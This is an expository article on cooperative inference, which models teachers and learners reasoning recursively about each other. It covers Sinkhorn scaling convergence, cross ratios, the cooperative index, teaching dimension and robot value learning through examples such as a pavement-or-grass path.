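# Cooperative inference: what happens when a teacher and a learner reason about each other to increasing depth

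## What is cooperative inference?

Cooperative inference is a mathematical model of communication between two agents who want to understand each other. The teacher knows something and chooses evidence to show the learner, who infers from it what the teacher had in mind. Because the learner knows that the teacher chose the evidence to help, the learner can infer more from it than from evidence that turned up by chance. The teacher can anticipate this and choose evidence accordingly, the learner can take that choice into account, and so on with no obvious place to stop. The model comes from cognitive science, where it describes how people teach by example and take hints. Roboticists and AI researchers have since adopted it for machines that must infer what a person wants from what they do.

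The idea behind cooperative inference is older than the mathematics. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Grice (1975) described talk as a joint effort in which each party expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires, and he called this expectation the Cooperative Principle. One of his examples is a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy. The writer praises only the pupil's English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The reader reasons that the writer knows the pupil, knows that more is wanted, and would have praised his philosophy if he honestly could. The reader concludes that the pupil is bad at philosophy, although the writer never states this. Grice applied the same principle to actions. For example, if I am mending a car and need four screws, I expect my helper to hand me four, not two or six. His procedure for working out an implied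 meaning already includes nested reasoning, in the step "he knows (and knows that I know that he knows)", but he gave no way to calculate with it.

### Evidence that somebody chose

A calculation needs a rule for learning from evidence, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. Write h for a hypothesis, the thing the teacher wants to convey, and d for a datum, the thing the teacher shows. Then

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / [sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′]

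The prior, P(h), is how probable the learner thought h before seeing anything. The likelihood, P(d | h), is how probable the datum would be if h were true. Dividing by the sum makes the learner's updated beliefs, the posterior, add up to one.

The learner's assumptions about how the data were chosen enter through the likelihood. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares several such assumptions. Under weak sampling, a speaker with the concept "cat" in mind points to a random object in the room and says truthfully whether it is a cat. She will often point to something like a desk, which tells the learner very little. Under strong sampling, she picks at random among the cats. This is somewhat more informative, because any one example is more probable if it comes from a small set than from a large one. A teacher instead picks the example that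 will lead the learner to the right concept, so the likelihood depends on what the learner would conclude.

Shafto and his colleagues tested whether people behave this way with a rectangle game. The teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner guess where it lies. Any two points inside the rectangle are equally true examples of it, but two opposite corners are far more useful than two points near the middle. Corrected for area, 87% of the points that the 18 students who taught placed inside the rectangle fell in its corner regions, compared with about half expected from random placement. Students who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves showed no such tendency. This is good evidence that people treat chosen examples differently from other examples, but it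 is not evidence that they do so by reasoning through rounds of "she thinks that I think". Shafto and his colleagues say that their model describes where the reasoning ends up, and that the mental process behind it may involve no explicit recursion.

The 2014 article grew out of a conference paper that Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman published in 2008. In *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2019) place that paper at the start of a series of formal models that all trace back to Grice. These models lacked a general theory of when such cooperation helps, and developing one required a version of the model that did not depend on particular examples such as rectangles and cats.

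### The two equations

*Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) reduces cooperative inference to a table and two equations. The teacher and learner share the table, called the consistency matrix, M. It has a row for each datum and a column for each hypothesis, and each entry measures how well that datum fits that hypothesis before either agent has reasoned about the other. In the simplest case, an entry is 1 if the datum and hypothesis are compatible and 0 if the datum rules the hypothesis out. Values in between can represent noisy measurements or doubt about which situation the agents are in.

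Now write T(d | h) for the probability that the teacher shows d when h is true, and L(h | d) for the probability that the learner gives to h on seeing d. Cooperative inference requires both of these to hold:

L(h | d) = T(d | h) × p(h) / [sum of the same product over all hypotheses]

T(d | h) = L(h | d) × q(d) / [sum of the same product over all data]

The first line is Bayes' rule, with the teacher's selection rule as the likelihood and p(h) as the learner's prior. In the second line, the teacher chooses a datum with probability proportional to the learner's resulting belief in the true hypothesis, multiplied by q(d), the teacher's prior preference for that datum.

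Each equation takes the other's result as input, so we can start with M, solve one equation, put the result into the other, and repeat. If both priors are uniform, this means dividing each column by its sum to get a teaching rule, dividing each row of the result by its sum to get a learning rule, and then repeating both steps. M can contain any non-negative numbers, because the first division turns them into probabilities.

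Shafto and colleagues included one more parameter, α, in the teacher's equation, which raises the learner's belief to the power α. At α = 1, the teacher chooses data in proportion to how strongly they lead the learner to believe the correct hypothesis. As α grows, she increasingly favors the single best datum. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 for all their results, and Yang and colleagues leave it out of their equations.

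### Pavement or grass

A small scene from Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, shows the machinery at work. A person walks to a goal while a robot watches. The robot knows that pavement is always fine to walk on, and it has to learn whether grass is too. There are two hypotheses and two data, and M looks like this:

| | Grass forbidden | Grass allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on pavement | 1 | 1 |
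| Walks on grass | 0 | 1 |

The 0 is there because walking on grass is incompatible with "grass forbidden". The first row is awkward because walking on pavement fits both hypotheses, and it is the only thing the person can show if grass is forbidden.

The recursion starts with the literal human, H0, who takes a good route without thinking about the robot. If grass is forbidden, she takes the pavement. If grass is allowed, both routes are equally good and she takes each half the time. Her choice probabilities are the columns of M, each divided by its sum.

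The literal robot, R0, assumes she is exactly this sort of person when it interprets her behavior. Suppose it starts out considering the two hypotheses equally likely, then sees her on the pavement. She would be there with probability 1 if grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is allowed, so the odds are two to one and the robot believes "forbidden" with probability 2/3. If she had walked on the grass, the robot would have been certain of "allowed".

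A human who wants the robot to learn can take this into account. The pedagogic human, H1, chooses actions that inform the literal robot. When grass is allowed, walking on it brings the robot's belief in the truth to 1, while keeping to the pavement leaves that belief at 1/3. Choosing in the proportion 1 to 1/3, she walks on the grass with probability 3/4. (Milli and Dragan's own pedagogic human always walks on the grass in this scene, which is what a teacher who picks only the best datum would do.)

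The last robot, R1, expects to be taught, so it interprets the human as H1. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call this robot pragmatic, after the branch of linguistics that studies what speakers imply. Milli and Dragan call it the pedagogic robot. Pavement now has probability 1 under "forbidden" and 1/4 under "allowed", so the odds are four to one in favor of "forbidden", and the robot believes it with probability 4/5.

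| Level | Human walks on grass when it is allowed | Robot takes pavement to mean "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

The human takes the same walk along the pavement in both rows. The robot's extra confidence comes from what she did not do, just as the reader of Grice's letter learns from the missing praise. That confidence is only as reliable as the assumption that she was trying to teach.

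An agent's level, or depth, is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other agent that it has carried out. The robot Rk interprets the human as Hk, and the human one level up, Hk+1, chooses her actions by reasoning about Rk. The numbering depends on which agent starts. Yang and colleagues use the same matrix but start with the learner, who splits the first row evenly because pavement fits both hypotheses. They get the same sequence, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, with the roles exchanged, so the learner has the 1/2 and the 3/4 and the teacher has the 2/3 and the 4/5.

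Another round from R1 would give 5/6 for the human and 6/7 for the robot. Further rounds slowly approach a pair of rules in which she always walks on the grass if she may, and the robot always takes her walking on the pavement to mean that she may not. This pair is a fixed point of the two equations, meaning that another round of reasoning changes neither the teaching rule nor the learning rule. Wang and colleagues proved that the alternating division converges for every finite table without an empty row or column.

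The equations also have other solutions. With uniform priors, one is the reverse code, in which grass means "forbidden" and pavement means "allowed". In another, the human chooses at random and the robot learns nothing. Shafto and colleagues point out that there are generally several solutions and that the starting distribution determines which one is reached. In the path example, M determines the solution. The reverse code would require the human to walk on grass she knows is forbidden, but M's entry for that choice is 0, and an entry that starts at 0 stays at 0 through every multiplication and division.

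### Robots that learn what a person wants

The standard technique for learning goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (a numerical score for outcomes) that would make a person's actions optimal or nearly so. It therefore treats the person as literal. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that this excludes most of what people do when they teach. For example, making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to get coffee. A person would do better to show it where the spare supplies are, even though that doesn't help make the current cup.

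Their alternative is the assistance game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same payoff, so their interests never conflict and the only difficulty is acting well together. The players are a human and a robot. At the start, a reward parameter θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both observe the state of the world and act, each sees the other's action, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. Because both gain when the robot learns θ, the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn, without either being instructed to.

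Their office-supplies example shows how the recursion starts. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She moves first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and a literal human makes two of them, worth 1.02. A robot that takes her to be literal learns only that θ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that she should make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, whereas a literal human would do so only at 0.5.

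So the robot's assumption about her gives her a reason to violate it. To interpret her correctly, the robot must then revise the assumption, which may give her a reason to change her behaviour again. In this example the revisions stop at once, because the robot would make the same things under the revised interpretation, but in general they may not stop. Fisac and colleagues describe the problem as an endless hierarchy of beliefs. The robot needs a belief about the human's objective, she needs a belief about the robot's belief to predict what it will do, the robot needs a belief about that, and so on.

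Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described one way to avoid this mutual reasoning. If the two players can agree on their strategies before the game begins, the best pair of strategies is the solution to a single-agent planning problem with incomplete information, so neither player has to reason about the other. They acknowledge that programming both players is infeasible when one of them is a person. Fisac and colleagues therefore borrowed the fixed point from Shafto's model of teaching in cognitive science, changing only the human's goal. The human in an assistance game wants the job done, and she teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot will do it better.

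An assistance game is also cooperative inference when its payoff depends only on how accurately the robot infers the human's reward function. Milli and Dragan describe such a game with two phases. The human gives a demonstration, then the robot gives its estimate of her reward function, and both receive a payoff based on the estimate's accuracy. The human is the teacher, the robot is the learner, reward functions are the hypotheses and demonstrations are the data.

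## Does the recursion settle, and on what?

In the path example, the robot's belief that pavement means "forbidden" rose from 2/3 to 4/5 to 6/7 as it reasoned more deeply. For other tables, we want to know whether the sequence settles, which teaching and learning rules it settles on, and how many rounds it takes to get close.

With uniform priors, p(h) and q(d) cancel from the two equations, so a full round of reasoning, such as from R0 to R1, divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum. Repeating these two steps is Sinkhorn scaling. Unequal priors change only the target sums of the rows and columns. The procedure is much older than cooperative inference. Knight (2006), in *The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm*, traces it to traffic-flow calculations in the 1930s and lists several fields that rediscovered it under other names. Aas (2012) notes in *Limit points of the iterative scaling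 procedure* that the Zürich City Council allocates seats with a version of it.

### Tables with as many data as hypotheses

Suppose M is square, with n data and n hypotheses. A diagonal of M is a choice of n entries, one in each row and one in each column. It need not run from corner to corner. Each diagonal pairs every datum with a different hypothesis, so it is a possible code. M permits that code if all the diagonal's entries are positive.

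Sinkhorn and Knopp (1967) proved in *Concerning nonnegative matrices and doubly stochastic matrices* that the alternating divisions converge to a doubly stochastic matrix, one whose rows and columns all sum to 1, if and only if M has at least one positive diagonal. The teacher's and learner's tables are identical in that limit.

Yang and colleagues give a short version of the proof, which tracks the product of the entries on a positive diagonal. Just after a row division, every row sums to 1, so the whole table sums to n and the n column sums average 1. The diagonal has one entry in each column, so dividing every column by its sum divides the diagonal's product by the product of all the column sums. Positive numbers that average 1 have a product of at most 1 (the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means), so this division cannot make the diagonal's product smaller. The same argument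 works for the next row division. The diagonal's product therefore never falls, and it never exceeds 1 because no entry of a normalized table does, so it must converge. It can converge only if the product of the column sums approaches 1, which requires every column sum to approach 1.

The path table has a single positive diagonal, which pairs pavement with "forbidden" and grass with "allowed". After successive divisions, the product of the diagonal's two entries is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. These products equal the human's and robot's probabilities at successive levels, because one of the two entries is always 1.

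The condition is also necessary. Every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which have a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it has a positive diagonal. The divisions never turn a zero into a positive number, so M must already have been positive along that diagonal.

The proof as sketched shows that the row and column sums settle, but it doesn't show that the entries stop drifting from one doubly stochastic matrix to another. The cross ratio, discussed below, rules out such drift because the divisions cannot change it.

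### Tables of other shapes

When the number of data a teacher can show differs from the number of hypotheses to convey, as it often does, the teacher's and learner's rules cannot end up as the same table. With three data and two hypotheses, for example, the learner's three rows each sum to 1, for a total of 3, while the teacher's two columns each sum to 1, for a total of 2.

Wang and colleagues look for a stable pair, meaning a learning table and a teaching table where dividing each column of the first by its sum gives the second, and dividing each row of the second by its sum gives back the first. With uniform priors, this is a fixed point of the recursion. They prove that the recursion converges to a stable pair for tables of any shape without an empty row or column. To do so, they first construct a stable pair that uses only positive entries of M, which is always possible, and then track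 a weighted version of the diagonal product to show convergence.

Seven years earlier, Aas described it as already known that the row-adjusted tables and the column-adjusted tables each converge, for any positive target sums. Wang and colleagues add the link to teaching and learning and a description of the limit. After reordering the rows and columns, a stable pair always splits into blocks, with zeros everywhere outside them. Within a block of the learning table, every column has the same sum, equal to the block's number of rows divided by its number of columns.

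In the first of two variations on the path example, two different rules might forbid the grass, one to protect seedlings and one to protect the robot's wheels. Pavement fits all three hypotheses, and grass fits only "allowed". The recursion ends with two blocks, one pairing grass with "allowed" and the other pairing pavement with both prohibitions. When the human shows pavement, the robot gives each prohibition probability 1/2. It has learned to stay off the grass but cannot tell why, and further reasoning will not help because no path the human could show would distinguish the two rules.

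The second variation is less intuitive. Go back to two hypotheses, but add a gravel path that is always fine to walk on, just like the pavement. The recursion then settles on these rules:

| | Learner: "forbidden" | Learner: "allowed" | Teacher, if forbidden | Teacher, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Gravel | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |

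In the original example, a human who may walk on the grass eventually always does so. Here she stays on a hard surface a third of the time, however deep the reasoning goes, and seeing her on pavement never raises the robot's belief that grass is forbidden above 3/4. The robot's beliefs total 3, or 1 for each surface. Because the whole table forms one block, each hypothesis must receive half of that total, or 3/2. Grass contributes 1 to "allowed", and the other 1/2 must come from pavement and gravel.

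In a better stable pair of rules, the human always chooses grass when it is allowed, and the robot always takes either hard surface to mean "forbidden". Another round would leave these rules unchanged. But the recursion does not reach them, and it would move away from them even if we started it close by. If the human takes pavement and gravel each with the same tiny probability when grass is allowed, one more round roughly doubles that probability.

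Part of the trouble is that a uniform prior treats pavement and gravel as two separate options, each with the same weight as grass. If we gave each half the weight of grass, so that together they counted as one option, the recursion would again approach the perfect code. So the fixed point depends on how the modeler divides up the things a teacher can show, which is easy to overlook when the formula uses uniform priors.

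### One limit, many fixed points

As the gravel example shows, the recursion has a unique limit for a given M, even though the two equations on their own have many solutions.

In the square case with uniform priors, every doubly stochastic matrix is a solution when it serves as both the teaching rule and the learning rule. Its rows and columns already sum to 1, so dividing by the sums changes nothing. In a two-by-two table, these matrices have some number p in two opposite corners and 1 − p in the other two. The path example's code has p = 1, its reverse has p = 0 and random choice has p = 1/2, but every other value between 0 and 1 is also a fixed point.

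The set of solutions grows with the table. For n data and n hypotheses, it is a continuous family with (n − 1)² free parameters, and it includes n! perfect one-to-one codes. When n is 10, there are about 3.6 million such codes, and the equations give no basis for choosing among them. Two agents who solved the equations without starting from a shared M would need some other way to choose the same one.

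M singles out one solution through its cross ratios. For a two-by-two table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the cross ratio is

(a × d) / (b × c)

Dividing the first row by any number r divides both a and b by r, and r cancels because one is in the numerator of the cross ratio and the other is in the denominator. Dividing the first column by s divides a and c by s, which cancels for the same reason. The second row and second column work the same way, so no sequence of row and column divisions can change the cross ratio.

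For larger tables, take any two positive diagonals and divide the product along one by the product along the other. Each diagonal has exactly one entry in every row and every column, so each division affects both products equally. (The argument needs the teacher to choose in plain proportion to the learner's belief. If α is not 1, she raises the entries to a power in every round, and that does change the ratio.)

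We can therefore find the limit without running the recursion. For example, the table with rows 4, 1 and 1, 1 has a cross ratio of 4. The limit has p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other, so its cross ratio is p² / (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 4 gives p / (1 − p) = 2, so p = 2/3. In general, the odds p / (1 − p) in a two-by-two limit are the square root of M's cross ratio. Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, derive the same formula in logarithmic form for a neural network that uses Sinkhorn scaling to mix parallel streams of data.

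Wang and colleagues proved in general that a square table M leads to a given doubly stochastic matrix exactly when the two are positive along the same diagonals and have the same cross ratios. Two quite different tables can therefore lead to the same fixed point. In one of their examples, the first table has the top row 3, 2, 1 and the second has 9, 20, 6. The products along the three positive diagonals are 3, 2 and 1 in the first table and 180, 120 and 60 in the second, so the ratios agree.

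This also completes the convergence proof. The recursion can't drift between two doubly stochastic matrices, because both would have M's cross ratios, and two different doubly stochastic matrices never share all of them. The limit is also the same whether the teacher or the learner goes first, because that only changes which division comes first, and neither kind of division affects the cross ratios.

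Entries that lie on no positive diagonal have no influence on the limit. In the path table, the entry for pavement and "allowed" is one of these, because the other entry on its diagonal is 0. Suppose we raise it from 1 to 1,000, so that a literal human who is free to use the grass hardly ever does. The literal robot then learns almost nothing from seeing her on the pavement. But the limit stays the same, and R1 already believes "forbidden" with probability 0.75, compared with 0.80 in the original example. So her old habits hardly matter once she is trying to teach, which is a strong assumption to make about a real person.

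Replacing the 0 has a much larger effect. Suppose people who know the grass is forbidden occasionally step on it anyway, so the 0 becomes 0.01. The cross ratio falls from infinity to 100. The odds in the limit are therefore 10 to 1, and the robot's confidence approaches about 0.91 instead of 1.

### How many rounds it takes

In the path example, we can work out the speed exactly. We write e for the entry for pavement and "allowed". Just after a column division, the pavement row contains 1 and e, so the next row division turns e into e / (1 + e). Just after a row division, the "allowed" column contains e and 1, so the next column division does the same. Each division therefore adds 1 to 1/e. The literal human has e = 1/2, so 1/e goes through 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on without end.

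So when walking on the grass is allowed, the human Hk does so with probability 1 − 1/(2k + 2), and the robot Rk takes pavement to mean "forbidden" with probability 1 − 1/(2k + 3). The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/k. The robot reaches 99% confidence at level 49 and 99.9% at level 499.

These formulas are shifted from those in the original papers. Yang and colleagues have the learner move first and number that step 1, so their learner's error is 1/(2k) and their teacher's is 1/(2k + 1). Wang and colleagues repeat the example but misprint the teacher's error as 1/(2k).

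Convergence is slow because of the entry that starts out positive but has a limit of 0. Dividing a positive number by a finite sum never gives 0, so the recursion can only shrink this entry gradually. Baradat and Ventre (2022), in *Convergence of the Sinkhorn algorithm when the Schrödinger problem has no solution*, note that convergence is fast, with the error shrinking by a roughly constant factor each round, when the limit is positive wherever the starting table is, a condition the path table doesn't meet.

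Aas gives a four-by-four example, with unequal target sums, in which several entries must shrink to 0. After 1,000 iterations, one of them was still 0.309. When he set those entries to 0 beforehand, the table came equally close to its limit in about three iterations. He also shows how to find these entries from the target sums and the positions of the zeros, without running the recursion. In the path example, deleting the entry for pavement and "allowed" leaves a table that is already the perfect code. An agent who noticed that this reading would eventually disappear could reach the fixed point without working through the levels.

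Tables with no zeros behave much better. Franklin and Lorenz (1989), in *On the scaling of multidimensional matrices*, bounded the speed for positive tables using a measure of distance called Hilbert's projective metric. After any number of rounds, the current table is just M with each row and each column multiplied by some number. We can therefore follow the list of row multipliers and the list of column multipliers instead of the table itself. For two lists x and y of positive numbers, the Hilbert distance is

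d(x, y) = log of the largest value of (xᵢ × yⱼ) / (xⱼ × yᵢ)

where i and j range over all positions. Multiplying a whole list by a constant leaves this distance unchanged. That is what we want here, because doubling every row multiplier and halving every column multiplier gives the same table.

We get the new row multipliers by multiplying the column multipliers by the matrix M and taking the reciprocal of each result. The new column multipliers come from the row multipliers in the same way, with M transposed. Taking reciprocals does not change the Hilbert distance. Garrett Birkhoff proved that multiplying by a positive matrix shrinks this distance to at most (√θ − 1) / (√θ + 1) times its former size, where θ is the largest cross ratio of any two rows and two columns of M. A full round contains two such multiplications, so it multiplies the distance to the final multipliers by at most the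 square of this factor. Rescaling rows and columns does not change cross ratios, so θ and the bound stay the same throughout the recursion.

For the table with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), θ is 4 and the factor per round is (1/3)², or 1/9. The next table compares how far the robot's confidence falls short of its limit in this case and in the path example.

| Level k | Path example | Table with rows 4, 1 and 1, 1 |
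|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.00061 |
| 10 | 0.043 | about 0.00000000001 |

As the smallest entry of M approaches 0, θ grows without limit and the factor approaches 1, so the bound becomes useless. Knight points out that the bound can also be very weak for larger tables, and he derived the exact long-run factor, which is the square of the limit's second singular value. For a doubly stochastic matrix, this singular value measures how much of any departure from an even spread can remain after we multiply by the matrix. It is 0 if every entry is equal and 1 for a perfect one-to-one code. In a two-by-two table, it is the difference between p and 1 − p, and Knight's factor equals the bound from Hilbert's metric.

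Among positive tables, those that lead to clearer codes take longer to settle. Li and colleagues measured this on four-by-four tables by counting the full rounds needed to bring every column sum to within 0.001 of 1. It took 13 rounds when the limit gave each datum's main hypothesis a probability of 0.85, 23 rounds at 0.925, and 81 at 0.985.

Whether the probability of a misstep on the grass is exactly zero or just small makes little difference until after many rounds of reasoning. R1, the robot that stops after one round, takes pavement to mean "forbidden" with probability 0.79 if occasional missteps are included and 0.80 if they are not, so it behaves almost identically in both cases. In the limit, the probabilities are 0.91 and 1, respectively.

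## How well does the fixed point communicate?

In the original path example, the recursion approaches a code that never fails. With a gravel path added, it settles on rules that sometimes leave the robot with the wrong idea. Yang and colleagues defined a number for comparing such outcomes, the transmission index (TI). It is the probability that the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher meant, averaged over all hypotheses:

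TI = [sum of T(d | h) × L(h | d) over every h and d] / (number of hypotheses)

Each product is the probability that the teacher shows d for h, times the probability that the learner then gives to h. The formula applies to any teaching rule and any learning rule, even a mismatched pair. With two hypotheses and a teacher who uses a perfect code, the index is 1 if the learner uses the same code, 1/2 if the learner guesses at random, and 0 if the learner reverses the code. The cooperative index (CI) is the transmission index at the fixed point that the recursion reaches from M.

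For the literal human and the literal robot on the path, the index is 2/3. If grass is forbidden, the human takes the pavement and the robot assigns probability 2/3 to the truth. If grass is allowed, she walks on it half the time, and the robot is then certain of the truth. The other half of the time she takes the pavement, and the robot assigns the truth a probability of only 1/3. The average is again 2/3. The index is 4/5 for H1 and R1, and 1 − 1/(2k + 3) for Hk and Rk. This approaches 1 as k grows, so CI = 1.

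In the gravel example, the literal pair scores 0.6 and the fixed point has a CI of 0.75. The better rules described earlier, which the recursion moves away from, would score 1. So CI measures the fixed point the agents reach, which may be worse than another one available to them.

With two different prohibitions and only two kinds of path, CI is 2/3, and no rules could raise it. The learner's beliefs add up to 1 for each datum, so the sum in the formula cannot exceed the number of data. With two data and three hypotheses, the index is therefore at most 2/3.

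### When the index reaches 1

For square tables, Yang and colleagues proved a representation theorem that says when communication is perfect. If M has at least one positive diagonal, these statements are equivalent:

- CI = 1.
- M has exactly one positive diagonal.
- We can reorder the rows and columns of M so that it is triangular, with positive entries along the main diagonal and only zeros on one side of it.

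The teacher and learner share one table in the limit, so CI is the sum of its squared entries divided by n. The entries sum to n, and squaring reduces any entry strictly between 0 and 1, so CI is 1 only if the limit is a one-to-one code. Entries on a positive diagonal cannot shrink to 0, because their product never decreases. If M has two positive diagonals, the entries on both stay positive in the limit, so some datum still has two possible meanings and CI is below 1.

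To see where the triangle comes from, suppose M has a single positive diagonal, which pairs each hypothesis with its own datum. If every datum also fitted a second hypothesis, we could move from a datum to its second hypothesis, then to that hypothesis's own datum, and so on until we returned to a datum we had already visited. Re-pairing the data around this loop would produce a second positive diagonal, so at least one datum must fit only its own hypothesis. We can remove that pair and repeat the argument on the smaller table. The order of removal is the triangular order. On the path, grass fits only "allowed", and once that pair is removed, pavement fits only "forbidden".

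Yang and colleagues compare this with machine teaching, in which the teacher picks the most effective data for a learner who does not reason about the teacher. The learner has to find a boundary, which lies at 1, 2 or 3. Numbers below the boundary are negative and the rest are positive. The teacher shows two labeled numbers, and the learner divides its belief equally among the boundaries that fit. Suppose the teacher has only these three data sets:

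| Data set | Boundary at 1 | Boundary at 2 | Boundary at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 negative, 1 positive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 2 positive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 negative, 3 positive | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Given the best data set for each boundary, the learner picks the correct boundary with probability 1, 1/2 and 1/3 respectively. Machine teaching therefore has an index of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 0.611. But the table is triangular, so CI is 1 at the fixed point. A learner who sees "0 negative, 2 positive" can reason that a teacher teaching boundary 1 would have used the first data set, which leaves boundary 2.

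The comparison reverses if the teacher may use all six informative pairs of numbers. Each boundary then has a pair that identifies it uniquely, such as "1 negative, 2 positive" for boundary 2. Machine teaching therefore reaches a CI of 1, while the recursion with uniform priors settles at about 0.73 because its teacher shows the unambiguous pair only half the time. The theorem does not cover this table, which has six rows and three columns. Whether deep reasoning beats one good choice thus depends on which data the modeler allows.

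### Some data must be impossible

In a triangular table with ten data and ten hypotheses, at least 45 of the 100 entries must be 0. A 0 means that the hypothesis rules out the datum. Wang and colleagues observe that most probabilistic models give every outcome a nonzero probability. They suggest that zeros are desirable in a model that people should be able to explain through examples, and they know of no principled reason to avoid them.

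If someone who knows that the grass is forbidden steps on it by accident, a robot using the original path table assigns probability 1 to grass being allowed, and no later evidence can change that. Replacing the table's 0 with 0.01 prevents this but lowers CI from 1 to about 0.83.

Yang and colleagues show the same effect in curve fitting. Their two hypotheses are that the points come from a straight line or from a parabola, with random noise added. The smaller data set has two points at x = −1, at heights ±a, and two at x = 0, at heights Δ ± a. The larger one adds two points at x = 1, at heights ±a. Δ is therefore the height of a bump in the middle, and a is the scatter around the curve. A line fits the four points as well as a parabola does, but it can't fit the bump in the six. Each entry of M is the likelihood of a data set under the best-fitting line or parabola.

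The result then depends on how the model treats large errors. Yang and colleagues tried three noise distributions with the same variance: a compact one, in which errors above a fixed size are impossible, a normal one, and a fat-tailed one, in which large errors are fairly common. With compact noise, every positive Δ has at least one value of a that gives CI = 1. Their compact distribution allows errors up to √5, about 2.24. The parabola misses each of the six points by a, so it stays possible while a is below √5. A line becomes impossible once Δ + 2a exceeds 2√5. A value of a just under √5 meets both conditions, however small Δ is.

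Normal and fat-tailed noise never make the line impossible, so CI stays below 1. It can still come close. For normal noise, the cross ratio of M gives odds of exp(Δ²/3) at the fixed point, whatever the value of a. CI is then 0.51 for a bump of 1, 0.67 for a bump of 2 and 0.91 for a bump of 3. A designer who needs reliable communication rather than perfect communication can therefore do without zeros if the data separate the hypotheses strongly enough. (Both agents can also raise the index by favoring their best options more strongly, which is the subject of the greediness parameter λ in the next section.)

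### Bounds for other tables

For square tables, Wang and colleagues give lower bounds on CI that can be computed without running the recursion. The simplest is 1/n. The n² entries of the limit sum to n, and the sum of their squares is smallest when every entry is 1/n. CI is then 1/n, and the learner does no better than by guessing.

Another lower bound is 1/d, where d is the number of positive diagonals of M. The limit is a weighted average of the one-to-one codes that M permits, so we can picture the teacher and the learner each independently drawing one of these codes at random, with the weights as probabilities. If they draw the same code, the message gets through. The chance of this is the sum of the squared weights, which is at least 1/d.

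In one of their examples, the question marks can be any non-negative numbers:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| d2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d3 | 1 | ? | 1 |

Because d2 fits only h2, every positive diagonal pairs the two, and the question marks do not affect the limit. The data d1 and d3 fit h1 and h3 equally well, so each ends up split evenly between them. The learner recovers h2 every time and each of the others half the time, which makes CI 2/3. The bounds are 1/3 from n = 3 and 1/2 from d = 2. CI exceeds 1/2 because both permitted codes pair d2 with h2, so the agents can communicate h2 even if they draw different codes. For the table with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), the two permitted codes have no pair in common, and CI is exactly 1/2.

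The bound from d is useful only when M has few positive diagonals. A table without zeros has n! of them, so 1/n is a better bound. Counting the diagonals of a large table can also take a long time. Wang and colleagues therefore give a bound that is easier to compute, based on the number of positive entries and the number of blocks in the table. In their five-by-five example, it improves the guarantee from 1/12 to 1/6, which is still weaker than the 1/5 guaranteed by 1/n.

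### How many examples it takes

The cooperative index measures how reliably the learner infers the hypothesis the teacher intended. In older work in computer science, *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) introduced the teaching dimension to measure how many examples the teacher needs. A teaching set for a hypothesis is a set of examples that fits it and no other hypothesis in the class, so any learner who rules out the hypotheses that don't fit will be left with the right one. The teaching dimension of a class of hypotheses is the size of the smallest teaching set for whichever hypothesis needs the most examples.

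A teacher needs two examples to convey a boundary on a line, one just on each side of it. *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of lecture slides, contrasts this with learning from n random examples, where the error shrinks roughly as 1/n, and with learning by choosing one's own questions, where the error roughly halves with each question.

A teaching set has to work for a learner who assumes nothing about the teacher's intentions, so it can be very large. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of n objects, of which either one or none belongs to the concept. If one does, the teacher can identify it with a single positive example. To convey "none", the teacher has to show all n objects as negative examples. But a learner who expects help could conclude "none" from one negative example, because a helpful teacher would have shown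 the positive one if it existed.

Their recursive teaching dimension builds in this reasoning. The teacher and learner first set aside the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, then the easiest of those that remain, and so on. The examples for each hypothesis only have to distinguish it from those still left, as *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2019) states explicitly. We removed pairs from a triangular table in the same order. If the examples chosen for each hypothesis form one row, the resulting square table is triangular and its CI is 1. In the example with n objects, n positive examples and one negative example are enough for all n + 1 hypotheses. Learning theorists also impose rules against prearranged codes, and a later section covers those rules.

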